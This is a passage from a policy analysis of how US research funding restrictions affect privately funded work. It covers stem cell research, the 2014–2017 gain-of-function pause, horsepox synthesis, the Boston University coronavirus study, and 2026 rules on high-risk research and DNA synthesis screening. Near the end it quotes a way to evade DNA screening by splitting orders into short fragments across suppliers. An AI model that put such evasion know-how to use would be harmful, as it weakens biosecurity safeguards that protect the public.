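A later dispute gives more direct evidence of how people react to doubts about funding. After Obama lifted the 2001 restriction, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, the Christian Medical Association and an embryo adoption agency sued NIH, arguing that its new funding rules violated the Dickey Amendment. On 23 August 2010, federal judge Royce Lamberth issued an injunction that stopped federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research while the case continued.

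Wadman reported in *Stem-cell work thrown into limbo* that NIH withdrew more than 60 proposals from review and suspended the next payments to 22 projects worth $54 million. The government read the order as covering even the old stem cell lines that Bush had approved. Linzhao Cheng, a stem cell scientist at Johns Hopkins, estimated that the order had stopped 40% of his laboratory's funding. He could still rely on generous support from the state of Maryland, and worried more about persuading younger scientists to enter a field that might become unfundable.

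The halt ended in early September, when an appeals court suspended the order, and NIH won the case before Lamberth the following July. In November 2010, while the outcome was still uncertain, Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, surveyed about 370 American stem cell scientists. He reported the results in *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). According to California Healthline, 50 of the scientists were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 were moving away from it, and 44 said that uncertainty was impeding their work. Some also put off hiring or had trouble with collaborations. According to *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), a press release from the journal's publisher, the scientists surveyed were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty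 than from the halt itself.

Most of this does not belong in c, because many of these scientists held or wanted the grants that the judge had stopped. But some scientists working with uncontroversial cells also reported harm, although the order did not affect their funding. Their answers make it more believable that a restriction can affect work beyond its target. However, the survey recorded what scientists said they planned, soon after a shock that many of them resented, and it did not cover companies.

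In a later analysis, *Policy Uncertainty, Ethical Controversy and Emerging Technologies*, Levine (2013) compared scientists in different states. Scientists in states that funded stem cell research, and so offered a second source of money, were substantially less likely to say that federal uncertainty was affecting their plans. Scientists already had legal permission to do the work, and state laws that declared it legal, or supported it without funding it, made no discernible difference.

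### Private research with less supervision

Private research that survives a funding restriction may continue under weaker oversight. Federal money normally comes with rules. Eighteen federal agencies follow the Common Rule, regulations for approving and overseeing research with human participants, although it does not fully cover embryos (Baker Institute, 2022). A government that withholds funding gives up one of the easiest ways to impose such rules. The National Academies' *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) describes a "void" left by the loss of federal funding and the oversight that comes with it.

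In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which combines egg and sperm in a laboratory dish, is an older example. In 1978 the Carter administration set up an ethics board to oversee embryo research, but the board never met after Ronald Reagan's election and never approved a project, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*. Gold explains in *Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2004) that the Dickey Amendment later ruled out federal funding for most IVF research. Clinics grew anyway on fees from patients. In 2023 IVF led to more than 95,000 American births, according to ASRM, the professional society for reproductive medicine. The President's Council on Bioethics pointed out in *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004) that embryo research supplies the experimental groundwork for many fertility techniques. In the United States, much of that groundwork must therefore have relied on private money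 and escaped the review that a grant would have required.

Decades without federal funding left the government with no leverage over private fertility clinics, according to the National Academies. In 2002 one of their committees considered whether scientists could prevent the cloning of babies through a voluntary moratorium, like the one they had once observed for some experiments on recombinant DNA, genetic material that combines pieces from different organisms. The committee thought it unlikely. When the government set up guidelines for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, nearly all American research biologists depended on federal grants and had good reason to fear losing them. Private fertility clinics had the equipment for reproductive cloning but received no federal grants that the government could withdraw.

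Federal grants would not necessarily have brought the whole fertility industry under supervision, since a clinic that earned its income from patients could have turned them down and carried on. According to the National Academies, privately funded stem cell research still had some oversight, because many federal regulations applied to it. Anyone who wanted to test a treatment on patients, for example, had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. The National Academies call the result a "patchwork", in which some standard protections might be missing and practice varied across the country.

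Some of that variation became visible when NIH began to consider newer lines for funding. In June 2010 it rejected 47 lines from Reproductive Genetics Incorporated, a private fertility clinic, because the application did not meet its ethical standards. Forty-two of them carried mutations for particular diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, which would have made them useful to researchers. NIH had already limited 27 Harvard lines to diabetes research because that was what the donors had agreed to. Owen-Smith and colleagues point out that NIH was applying new standards to old lines, so a rejection does not prove that anyone had behaved badly at the time. Even so, the decisions kept other scientists from using federal money to study some of what private laboratories had produced.

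In April 2005 the National Academies tried to fill the gap with voluntary guidelines for companies as well as universities, written without government involvement. Under the guidelines, each institution should set up a committee that includes scientists, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public to review and approve any new stem cell line. Donors must give consent and receive no payment. No laboratory should grow a human embryo for more than 14 days or breed animals that have received human embryonic stem cells. Because the guidelines carried no penalties, the National Academies called on journals, private funders and research institutions to require compliance.

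Most major American research institutions had adopted all or most of the guidelines by 2010, according to the National Academies (2010). The guidelines were voluntary, but public funding gave them some of their force. California and several other states that regulated or funded the research used them as a template for their own rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Research Standards Offered* had predicted that the guidelines could become regulations in practice if California's new stem cell agency adopted them. Companies that took no public money could still ignore them, and even institutions that adopted them did not always comply fully. Some universities and states declined to require consent from every egg and sperm donor, and New York allowed researchers to pay women who donated eggs.

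### The size of the indirect effect

The project counts allow a rough estimate of c for the cell therapy industry. If American companies had expanded at the same rate as foreign ones after 1997–2000, they would have started about 19 projects a year in 2001–03. They started 17, a shortfall of 11%. There was no shortfall relative to their own earlier record. The comparison with foreign companies is useless for later years. It gives a shortfall of 54% for 2004–08 and 69% for 2009–11, even though the restriction was over for most of 2009–11. By then, the comparison mainly reflects how few projects foreign companies had started with.

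A reasonable guess is that c was between zero and 0.1 across the industry in the first years, although the 2005 dip may include a larger, short-lived effect. A value of 0.1 hardly changes the earlier estimates of how much other funders replaced. If the government withheld money for 60% of the field, it raises the estimated replacement rate for 2002–03 from 0.02 to 0.08.

The effect was probably much larger for making new stem cell lines. American papers on this work had a shortfall of about half in 2002–05. If a lack of federally funded users caused it, c for this one activity may have been close to 0.5, though the estimate rests on a handful of papers.

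The policy's effect on private work depended on what that work needed from universities. A laboratory making stem cell lines needed university scientists to use the lines, and a company developing a therapy from embryonic cells needed discoveries and trained staff that grants had largely paid for. Most cell therapy companies worked with other cells, for which public research money was still growing, so they were at less risk unless their investors panicked. Fertility clinics needed federal research money least, because they had paying patients and could test and refine their techniques while treating those patients.

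## The 2014–2017 pause on gain-of-function funding

Stem cell research had private backers from the start, and donors and state governments later replaced much of the money the federal government withheld. Experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous had few such backers. The US health department paid for most of them, so its refusal to fund them could stop a large part of the field, even though it put no new legal limits on private laboratories.

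### The accidents and the announcement

The controversy began about three years before the pause, when scientists altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could pass between mammals. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, describes the debate that followed and the voluntary moratorium that H5N1 researchers observed in 2012 and 2013.

Three unrelated accidents then made the government doubt its own laboratories. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory in June 2014, potentially exposing many workers. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. A third accident, at a government laboratory handling bird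 flu, came to light at about the same time. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they suggested that even well-regarded laboratories made basic mistakes, which would matter far more with a virus made more contagious.

On 17 October 2014, the government announced that it would stop releasing new money for the covered experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily, "whether federally funded or not" (White House, quoted by the Missouri public radio station KBIA, 2014). An agency head could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

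Scientists with running grants had less freedom to ignore the voluntary part of the pause than it seemed. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), a notice issued the same day, NIH said it would provide no new or "continuation" funding for covered work. NIH usually pays a multi-year grant in yearly instalments, so a grantee who ignored the request could expect trouble getting the next one. Some researchers told reporters that they had received "cease-and-desist" letters. Privately funded laboratories did not depend on these instalments. NIH also did not extend the request to them, since it encouraged only the "currently-funded research community" to join the voluntary pause.

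The government expected to have a new policy within a year. It took three years and two months.

### The projects that stopped

NIH first identified 18 projects that might include covered experiments, and its infectious disease institute, NIAID, wrote to at least 14 institutions. Shea points out that NIAID had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 budget year alone, so the pause affected a very small part of its work. *Meeting Minutes* (2014), from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, records a White House official saying that the projects NIH identified were the only federally funded ones he knew of that might fall under the pause. CDC had decided that its projects did not count, and the Agriculture Department's bird flu research did not count because it took place in poultry rather than mammals.

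The number of paused projects later settled at 21. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told reporters in December 2017 that 10 of them had eventually received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The earliest exemptions went to work on animal models of SARS and MERS, which scientists need to test treatments and vaccines. At least two of the 11 projects without exemptions, which NIH had awarded in 2013, waited more than three years before the health department cleared them to continue in 2018.

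The pause also affected scientists outside the United States, where an American ban would not ordinarily apply, because a funder can refuse money to an applicant anywhere. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, had proposals on hold until the pause ended. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a flu researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told NPR (2014) that his approved studies of H5N1 transmission would stop too.

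Mark Denison, who studied coronaviruses at Vanderbilt University, told the advisory board that the pause affected few laboratories but had a significant impact on them. A large laboratory could move its staff to other projects, while a small one that specialised in the restricted work might have nothing else to do.

### How much of the field depended on federal money

Shea describes the research as "predominantly" funded by the health department. White House officials later told GAO that they had understood the same when they wrote the policy that replaced the pause. Neither source gives a percentage, and the officials could not say how much of the research was privately funded. Still, one would expect a high federal share, because the promised benefits were earlier warning of pandemics and better preparation for them, which public health agencies want but few companies can sell. The work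 also requires expensive high-containment laboratories.

The number of paused projects gives a rough estimate of F, the fraction of the field that stopped. The table is based on the assumptions that the 21 paused projects were all the federally funded ones, that nobody else took over the projects that lost funding, and that no private research stopped.

| Federal share of the American field | Projects in the field | Stopped, if no exemptions | Stopped, after 10 exemptions |
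|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 26 | 80% | 42% |
| 95% | 22 | 95% | 50% |

Exemptions roughly halved the pause's effect. They kept more research going than other funders did, unless those funders paid for more than about a third of the field. A stricter government could have stopped most of the field with the same kind of funding pause.

These figures are crude. The table overstates how much work stopped, because paused projects often included experiments that could continue. But it also shows no lost time for exempted projects, which may have waited months.

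The assumption that nobody replaced the money is probably close to the truth. New money came slowly even in stem cell research, and virologists who wanted to make bird flu more contagious had much less to offer a donor. They also had reason to think the pause would end within a year, so waiting made more sense than looking for new funding.

A policy meant to prevent a pandemic should be judged by the share of risky research it stops worldwide. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers on gain-of-function and loss-of-function research from 2000 to mid-2022 and found researchers with American affiliations on about half of them. This category is much broader than the experiments in the pause, since loss-of-function research removes or weakens a property of an organism. But if the risky subset was split the same way, stopping 42% of American work would have stopped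 only about 21% of the work worldwide.

### Whether anyone else paused

There is very little evidence of how privately funded laboratories responded to the request. The announcement created no register of private projects and included no request for anyone to report whether they had stopped. Eight years later, White House officials could not say how much private research existed, so they could not have known how much of it had paused.

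*Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) summarizes interviews that the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific conducted with 86 researchers, officials and industry representatives. One researcher said that a biotechnology company he worked with had paused every study that the public might perceive as gain-of-function, including types of study that the government had exempted. The account is second-hand and leaves out who paid for the studies, and the company's reason was public relations rather than the government's request. It suggests that controversy can stop work that no rule forbids, which is the kind of indirect effect that c is meant to capture, but one anecdote isn't enough to estimate c.

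The interviews provide more information about people who depended on grants. Several institutions interpreted the definition of covered research so cautiously that they probably stopped projects unnecessarily. Some senior scientists were unwilling to put students on gain-of-function projects in case another pause delayed their degrees. The manager of one high-containment laboratory said that training new researchers had taken up 70% of her time in 2012 and now took about 5%. That decline started before the pause, so the wider controversy must account for some of it.

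Meyer and Casagrande also cite an informal poll of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, published in January 2015. More than a quarter said they had become less likely to work on influenza, SARS or MERS, 5% said more likely, and half had not changed their plans. Scientists who disliked the pause had an incentive to emphasize its harms, and respondents may not have acted on their stated plans. But the answers resemble those of stem cell scientists during the 2010 court case, when doubt about future funding also discouraged people. If young researchers did leave, private laboratories would eventually have had fewer trained virologists to hire.

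Foreign laboratories are even harder to assess. Fouchier's delayed proposals show the effect of withholding American money, but they don't show whether scientists with other funding complied. Several postdoctoral researchers told the interviewers that they were strongly considering jobs abroad, which would have moved some of the work rather than ended it.

### A review that covered only funded work

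The pause ended on 19 December 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explained that the health department would now review the riskiest proposals before NIH decided whether to fund them. The department's new framework applied to experiments "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous version of any pathogen that could already cause a pandemic, not just the three groups of viruses covered by the pause. It excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance work and vaccine development.

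The framework applied only to proposals seeking health department funding, although the biosecurity board had recommended in 2016 that the government look for ways to oversee such research regardless of who paid for it. Officials told GAO that they had concentrated on federally funded research because they understood that it made up most of the field. When the pause ended, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and long-standing critic of the experiments, argued that the government should have extended it to privately funded work.

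The officials' reasoning was defensible as a description of 2017, but it made the policy depend on a high federal share of funding, which nobody was measuring. That share can fall if a company hopes to develop a product from the research or a wealthy donor decides to fund it. GAO warned that the health department might not know about a private laboratory unless the laboratory handled pathogens on a legally regulated list. In 2009, GAO had recommended that a single federal body regularly evaluate all high-containment laboratories. The White House rejected the idea, and nobody had carried it out by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

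By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the department for review under the framework. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth did not receive funding. The number may be low because few scientists wanted to do this kind of work or go through the review. Agencies may also have interpreted the rule narrowly, since GAO found no agreed standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

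### Horsepox

In March 2017, while the pause was still in force, the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it had paid scientists at the University of Alberta, in Canada, to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out. The company wanted to develop a new smallpox vaccine. George Mason University's *Mason Biodefense Head Sees Little Reason to Recreate Horsepox in Lab* (2018) reports the objections of Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist there, who saw a very small market for such a vaccine and a large potential for misuse. The main fear was that publishing the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox itself.

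According to the University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018), a private research contract from Tonix paid for the horsepox synthesis, but a long history of grants from two Canadian public agencies had made it possible. The study appeared in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

The American pause would not have covered the horsepox project even if NIH had paid for it, because horsepox is not an influenza, SARS or MERS virus. The project therefore does not prove that private funding allowed work to escape the pause. US policies on *dual-use research*, meaning research that somebody could misuse to cause harm, did not cover the project either. NTI's *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks*, a commentary from a security think tank, gives three reasons: the work took place in Canada, a private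 company paid for it, and the policies' list of pathogens omitted horsepox. The second reason needs a qualification, because a 2014 policy covered some privately funded work at institutions that also took federal money. The omission from the list would probably have been enough by itself to exclude the project.

Pandora Report's *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the American rules. The biosecurity policies, read literally, would not have applied to the project. Ordinary biosafety rules probably would have led a university committee to review it for the risk of accidental exposure, but the committee might not have considered whether somebody could misuse the results.

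Unlike the US pause, Canadian oversight of dual-use research applies whoever pays, but it leaves the institution to assess the risk and plan how to reduce it, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*. David Evans, who led the horsepox research, discussed its scope with the Canadian authorities, and the project went ahead. Koblentz argued that the Canadian rules should have caught it. A rule that covers private money can still fail if it relies on a university to judge its own project.

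The horsepox work is relevant to the argument's second premise, that other funders can replace the government. A company paid for controversial work on a virus because it hoped to sell a vaccine. The paused influenza experiments offered a less obvious product, and other funders could replace government money much more often when pathogen research has a clear one.

### Boston University

A dispute in 2022 tested the framework more directly, because the research took place in the United States, at a university with NIH grants. On 14 October, Boston University scientists posted a paper on a hybrid of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. Within days, a British newspaper accused them of creating a deadly new strain, and officials were asking why nobody had told NIH.

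The university gave two reasons in a statement published in *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), an article in its research magazine, The Brink. First, it had paid for the experiments itself. The paper acknowledged federal grants because they had helped develop tools the scientists used, and the university did not believe that funding for tools created a duty to report. Second, it said the research involved no gain of function, and that the scientists would have stopped and reported it if they had seen evidence of one.

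Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, was less categorical. He called it "a murky world" in an interview with the news site STAT, quoted in Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, but maintained that the university did not need to report work that NIH was not funding. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's Public Health Commission had both approved the study, according to Branswell's *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* (2022).

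The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research* reports that NIH agreed NIAID had neither reviewed the experiments nor issued awards for them. Even so, NIH said it was examining whether its grants policy applied and whether the work should have gone through federal review. Emily Erbelding, a senior official at NIAID, said the scientists' grant application had not specified this line of research. She said that if they had told the institute, it could have sent the proposal to the health department's review committee, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

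NIH's deputy director for outside research then wrote to the university. The letter, *Preprint with Dr. Mohsan Saeed as corresponding author* (Lauer, 2022), noted that the paper cited five NIH grants and gave the university five days to explain how each was connected to the experiments. The university replied on the deadline (Waters, 2022). It said that the scientists should not have cited three of the grants, because the study was outside their scope, but were right to acknowledge the other two, which had paid for laboratory instruments they used.

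Unlike the stem cell laboratories that bought duplicate equipment, Boston University openly used federally funded instruments and treated this as a question of proper acknowledgement. If a funding condition applies to all work done with tools that public money helped to create, very little university research is outside it, but if it applies only to experiments that a grant pays for, a university can avoid it by using its own money for the sensitive part.

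GAO shares that narrower reading, under which the framework applies only to applications for funding from the health department. If that reading is correct and the university described its funding accurately, its first reason was sufficient on its own.

The second reason was weaker, because the hybrid was less lethal to mice than the original strain but more lethal than Omicron, the other strain in the hybrid. Whether it counted as more dangerous therefore depended on which strain it was compared with. Lipsitch said that the experiments were "unquestionably" gain-of-function but added that the term includes many harmless ones, according to CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*. The Food and Drug Administration had helped conduct a similar study that summer, and its reviewers had decided that the framework did not cover it.

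The exchange of letters settled which grants the paper should cite, but not whether a university must report such an experiment when it pays for the work itself. Gillum and Vogel (2022) attributed the confusion to policies that are conditions of funding rather than laws, with no legal penalty for getting them wrong. They made an exception for the pathogens that the government regulates by law, but the hybrid was not on that list. The only laboratory-made coronaviruses on it were those that combined the COVID-19 virus with the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak.

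NIH still had some leverage over Boston University that it would have lacked over a company like Tonix. It could demand an explanation within five days because the university held NIH grants and presumably wanted more.

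## Stretching a funding condition to cover privately paid work

NIH's grants to Boston University gave it some influence even over experiments it had not funded. The US government has also made wider use of institutions' dependence on its money. It has set funding terms that cover everything an institution does, and it has told grantees which suppliers to buy from, in the hope that the suppliers would change how they treat all their customers. Congress has also stopped a regulator from approving something that private companies may not do without approval.

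### The leverage test

A simple inequality expresses a funder's leverage over a recipient. Let M be the federal money at risk, p the chance that the funder discovers a breach and actually withdraws the money, and V the value of the restricted work to the recipient. A recipient that weighs only these things will comply when

pM > V

Suppose a university receives $400 million a year in federal money for the life sciences and could lose all of it for five years, which makes M $2 billion. A foundation offers to pay for a restricted experiment that the university values at $4 million. The university should refuse if it thinks the chance of the full penalty is greater than 1 in 500.

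A company with no federal funding has none to lose, so however vigilant the funder is, the company will carry on as long as the work is worth anything to it. A company with a small grant is in nearly the same position. If it receives $1 million a year, it can lose at most $5 million over five years. If the restricted work could lead to a product worth $50 million, the company would continue even if it knew the funder would find out. It could also give up the grant to avoid the condition.

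Whether the university is deterred depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the funder would cancel only the responsible scientist's $1 million grant, the university would lose less than the experiment is worth, so even certain enforcement would not deter it. A threat to the whole institution's funding is much stronger but harder to believe, because a funder that cut off a major university for five years would also lose the research it was paying for. The second Trump administration's cuts to research grants have probably made such threats more believable.

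Institutions are often more cautious than this arithmetic implies. Under the 2001 stem cell policy, some universities built separate laboratories that NIH had never asked for. Many would probably turn down the foundation's experiment even if the risk were much smaller than 1 in 500.

### Conditions on the funded project

The narrowest condition covers only the project the government pays for. The 2014 pause and the review framework that replaced it both took this form, so a scientist could do the same experiment with other money. Such conditions can also leave gaps between agencies. The White House's 2017 guidance on reviewing risky pathogen research addressed federal funders in general, but only the health department set up a review process in response, according to the Congressional Research Service.

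Human embryo research provides a recent example. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli, a cell biologist at Columbia University, reported editing human embryos at the one-cell stage with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* lists the funders as a research institute in Prague, the New York Stem Cell Foundation, a Korean fund for regenerative medicine, and Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos. Columbia receives substantial federal research funding, but the Dickey Amendment applies to the project rather than the university, so the team could lawfully do the work with nonfederal money.

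No law required an ethics review of the experiments either. Megan Allyse, a bioethicist at Case Western Reserve University, told the magazine that universities generally send such work to their review committees anyway, and Egli said the Columbia team had gone through that review. Federal standards had some influence on the project only because the university chose to apply them.

### Conditions on the whole institution

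When a funding condition covers a whole institution, researchers there cannot avoid it by switching to private money. The US government introduced such a condition in September 2014, a month before the gain-of-function pause, in a policy on dual-use research. An institution that took federal money for the life sciences had to review all its work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of worrying experiment, whoever was paying. The policy did not cover companies and institutes without federal life sciences funding, or work with unlisted organisms, such as the coronavirus hybrid at Boston University.

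Such a condition seems compatible with the *Landor* ruling, because the university itself accepts the terms. A university scientist funded only by private money has made no agreement with the government, so the condition can reach that scientist only through the university.

The White House tried to go further with Executive Order 14292, issued on 5 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in others with inadequate oversight. It also called for suspending funding for such research in the United States until new rules were ready. Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for the work.

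The order also directed the White House science office to develop and implement a strategy for governing research without federal funding. Previous policies had not covered companies that took no federal money, but the 2014 policy did cover some privately paid work at federally funded institutions. The Congressional Research Service is therefore only partly right when it writes that previous policies had not covered research without federal funding.

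The science office had 120 days to revise or replace the existing oversight policy, but took almost 15 months. The White House released the new policy on 28 July 2026, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2014 institutional policy and several others. Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers work with any biological agent, rather than a list of pathogens, if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent easier to transmit or more resistant to treatment, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund such research. If research only might produce one of these outcomes, an agency can fund it after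 an independent review body confirms that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

One of the seven outcomes is the recreation of an extinct or eradicated agent, which closely resembles the horsepox project that earlier American rules missed. But the definition matters only to those the policy binds, so a company like Tonix that took no federal money for life sciences research could still use its own money to pay a Canadian university for such work.

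The policy binds every institution, including any company, that receives federal money for life sciences research. Each institution must check all of its life sciences research against the definitions, including work that isn't federally funded. Once a year, it must report to its main federal life sciences funder any privately paid research that is dangerous or potentially dangerous.

However, the policy does not clearly require the institution to stop the privately paid work. Funded institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to develop plans and procedures to prevent and stop dangerous research. The policy also requires them to adopt policies for "identifying and addressing" such research across all their life sciences work, and a cautious university lawyer could read "addressing" as a duty to end it. The more specific passage about stopping research weighs against that reading, as does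 the scope section, which applies the prohibition and the federal review only to federally funded projects.

An institution that breaks the rules on oversight, tracking or reporting may immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. Because of that wording, an institution that makes false statements could be liable for three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

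These are roughly the penalties in the imaginary university example, but for privately paid work they apply to concealing the research, not to doing it. The university risks $2 billion if it hides the foundation's $4 million experiment, but if it accepts the experiment and reports it each year, it has apparently broken no rule and formally risks nothing. The policy therefore gives the university a strong reason to report the work and a much weaker one to refuse it.

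The university might still refuse, because the agency that receives the report also decides on the university's grants. Administrators may not want to tell NIH every year that a donor is paying for experiments the government considers too dangerous to fund. This pressure is informal and will vary with the administration and the agency.

If a university did hide a project, the government might well not find out. Scientists who apply for federal money must declare whether their proposed research is covered, and the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A privately paid project involves no federal proposal, so there is no declaration to audit. The government would have to rely on the university's own checks or on a colleague reporting the work.

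The reports could be useful even if no project stops. When the government replaced the 2014 pause, nobody was measuring how much of the research private funders paid for. The reports will show some of the privately funded work, but they will leave out laboratories that take no public money for the life sciences, and private work is hardest to see in those laboratories.

Under the policy, those laboratories are also "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts. This gives the government some leverage over companies that hope to do business with it later. If a company sees a one in ten chance of winning a $20 million contract, losing eligibility would mean an expected loss of $2 million in contract revenue. The expected loss from ignoring the warning is smaller if the government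 might not enforce it. The warning should have no effect on a company that never expects to want federal money.

A company that already has a grant might be able to avoid the condition by moving the restricted work to a separately incorporated affiliate that takes no federal money. The policy defines a research institution as any legal entity that conducts life sciences research, so on a literal reading the affiliate would count as a separate institution. Agencies could close this gap in their funding terms, for example by making a recipient responsible for its affiliates.

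Purely computational research is also outside the prohibition, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a funded scientist proposes to make an agent designed this way.

The policy's first footnote acknowledges that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all American entities from conducting or funding dangerous gain-of-function research. It leaves privately funded research to a working group from several agencies, which will explore possible regulations and legislation. This is much less than the executive order had asked for, which was a strategy that the science office would put into effect.

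It is too early to know how much private work the policy will change. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned implementation date, but institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The policy's broad definitions could lead cautious institutions to stop more work than the rules require, as in 2014, but this time including privately paid projects. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had wanted the 2014 pause to cover private laboratories, said implementation could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

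### Conditions on suppliers

A funder can also influence private laboratories through the companies that supply them. Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the DNA. Some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. Somebody could use either method to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, so the government wants suppliers to check customers' identities and what they order.

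In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of life sciences grants that recipients buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed its screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Executive Order 14292 called for a revision or replacement of the framework, and the White House issued one on 5 November 2026.

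Under the new policy, grantees must buy from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a certified supplier must verify its customers and check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

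This condition can affect companies that hold no federal grants. A supplier that ignores it breaks no law, but it loses every customer whose research depends on federal money. In the leverage test, M is the supplier's profit from sales to grantees, and V is what it saves by not screening. The value of p is close to 1, because grantees enforce the rule by buying elsewhere. A supplier that earns $5 million a year from grantees and could screen its orders for $1 million has an obvious reason to screen, but a supplier that sells only to private customers does not.

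The funding condition affects private customers only if their supplier decides to screen everyone. That may be simpler than running separate systems for public and private orders, and a manufacturer may not want to build a second version of its machine for private buyers. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that rules covering whole institutions and all relevant federal research funding would quickly lead the market to adopt screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for access to the American market could also spread screening abroad.

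NTI is less optimistic. Nothing requires a supplier to screen its private customers, and according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. A rule based on research funding reduces the responsible firms' disadvantage but does not remove it, which is one reason major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market.

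Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that somebody could also get around the policy by ordering many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and joining them together. The policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and it only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. Both points come from *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of coverage in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry out its part quickly.

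Screening is designed to keep dangerous sequences from buyers with no legitimate use for them. Even if screening were universal, a private laboratory that passed the customer checks could probably still order what it needed for a risky but lawful experiment, so screening would not work like a research pause.

### Withholding money from the regulator

The widest-reaching of these measures works through the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rather than through research grants. A company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA before testing a new drug or biological product on people in the United States. Congress has used the FDA's budget to prevent such trials for embryos with heritable genetic changes, which a resulting child could pass on to later generations.

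The restriction is a rider, a clause attached to a spending bill. Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Gene Editing* traces it to Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, and the budget for fiscal year 2016. The current rider stops the FDA from spending money to receive an application for research that involves deliberately creating or modifying an embryo to carry a heritable change. According to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), it also bars any such application from taking effect. The agency therefore cannot consider whether a trial would be safe or worthwhile. Nita Lowey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2019, called this a "blanket denial" in Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

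The rider restricts only the FDA's spending, but it blocks private trials because another law already forbids them without the agency's permission. Without that law, companies could proceed even if the FDA had no money to review their trials. Congress could not use this method for most pathogen experiments because they have no approval process to block. The Congressional Research Service notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, with a partial exception for listed pathogens and toxins.

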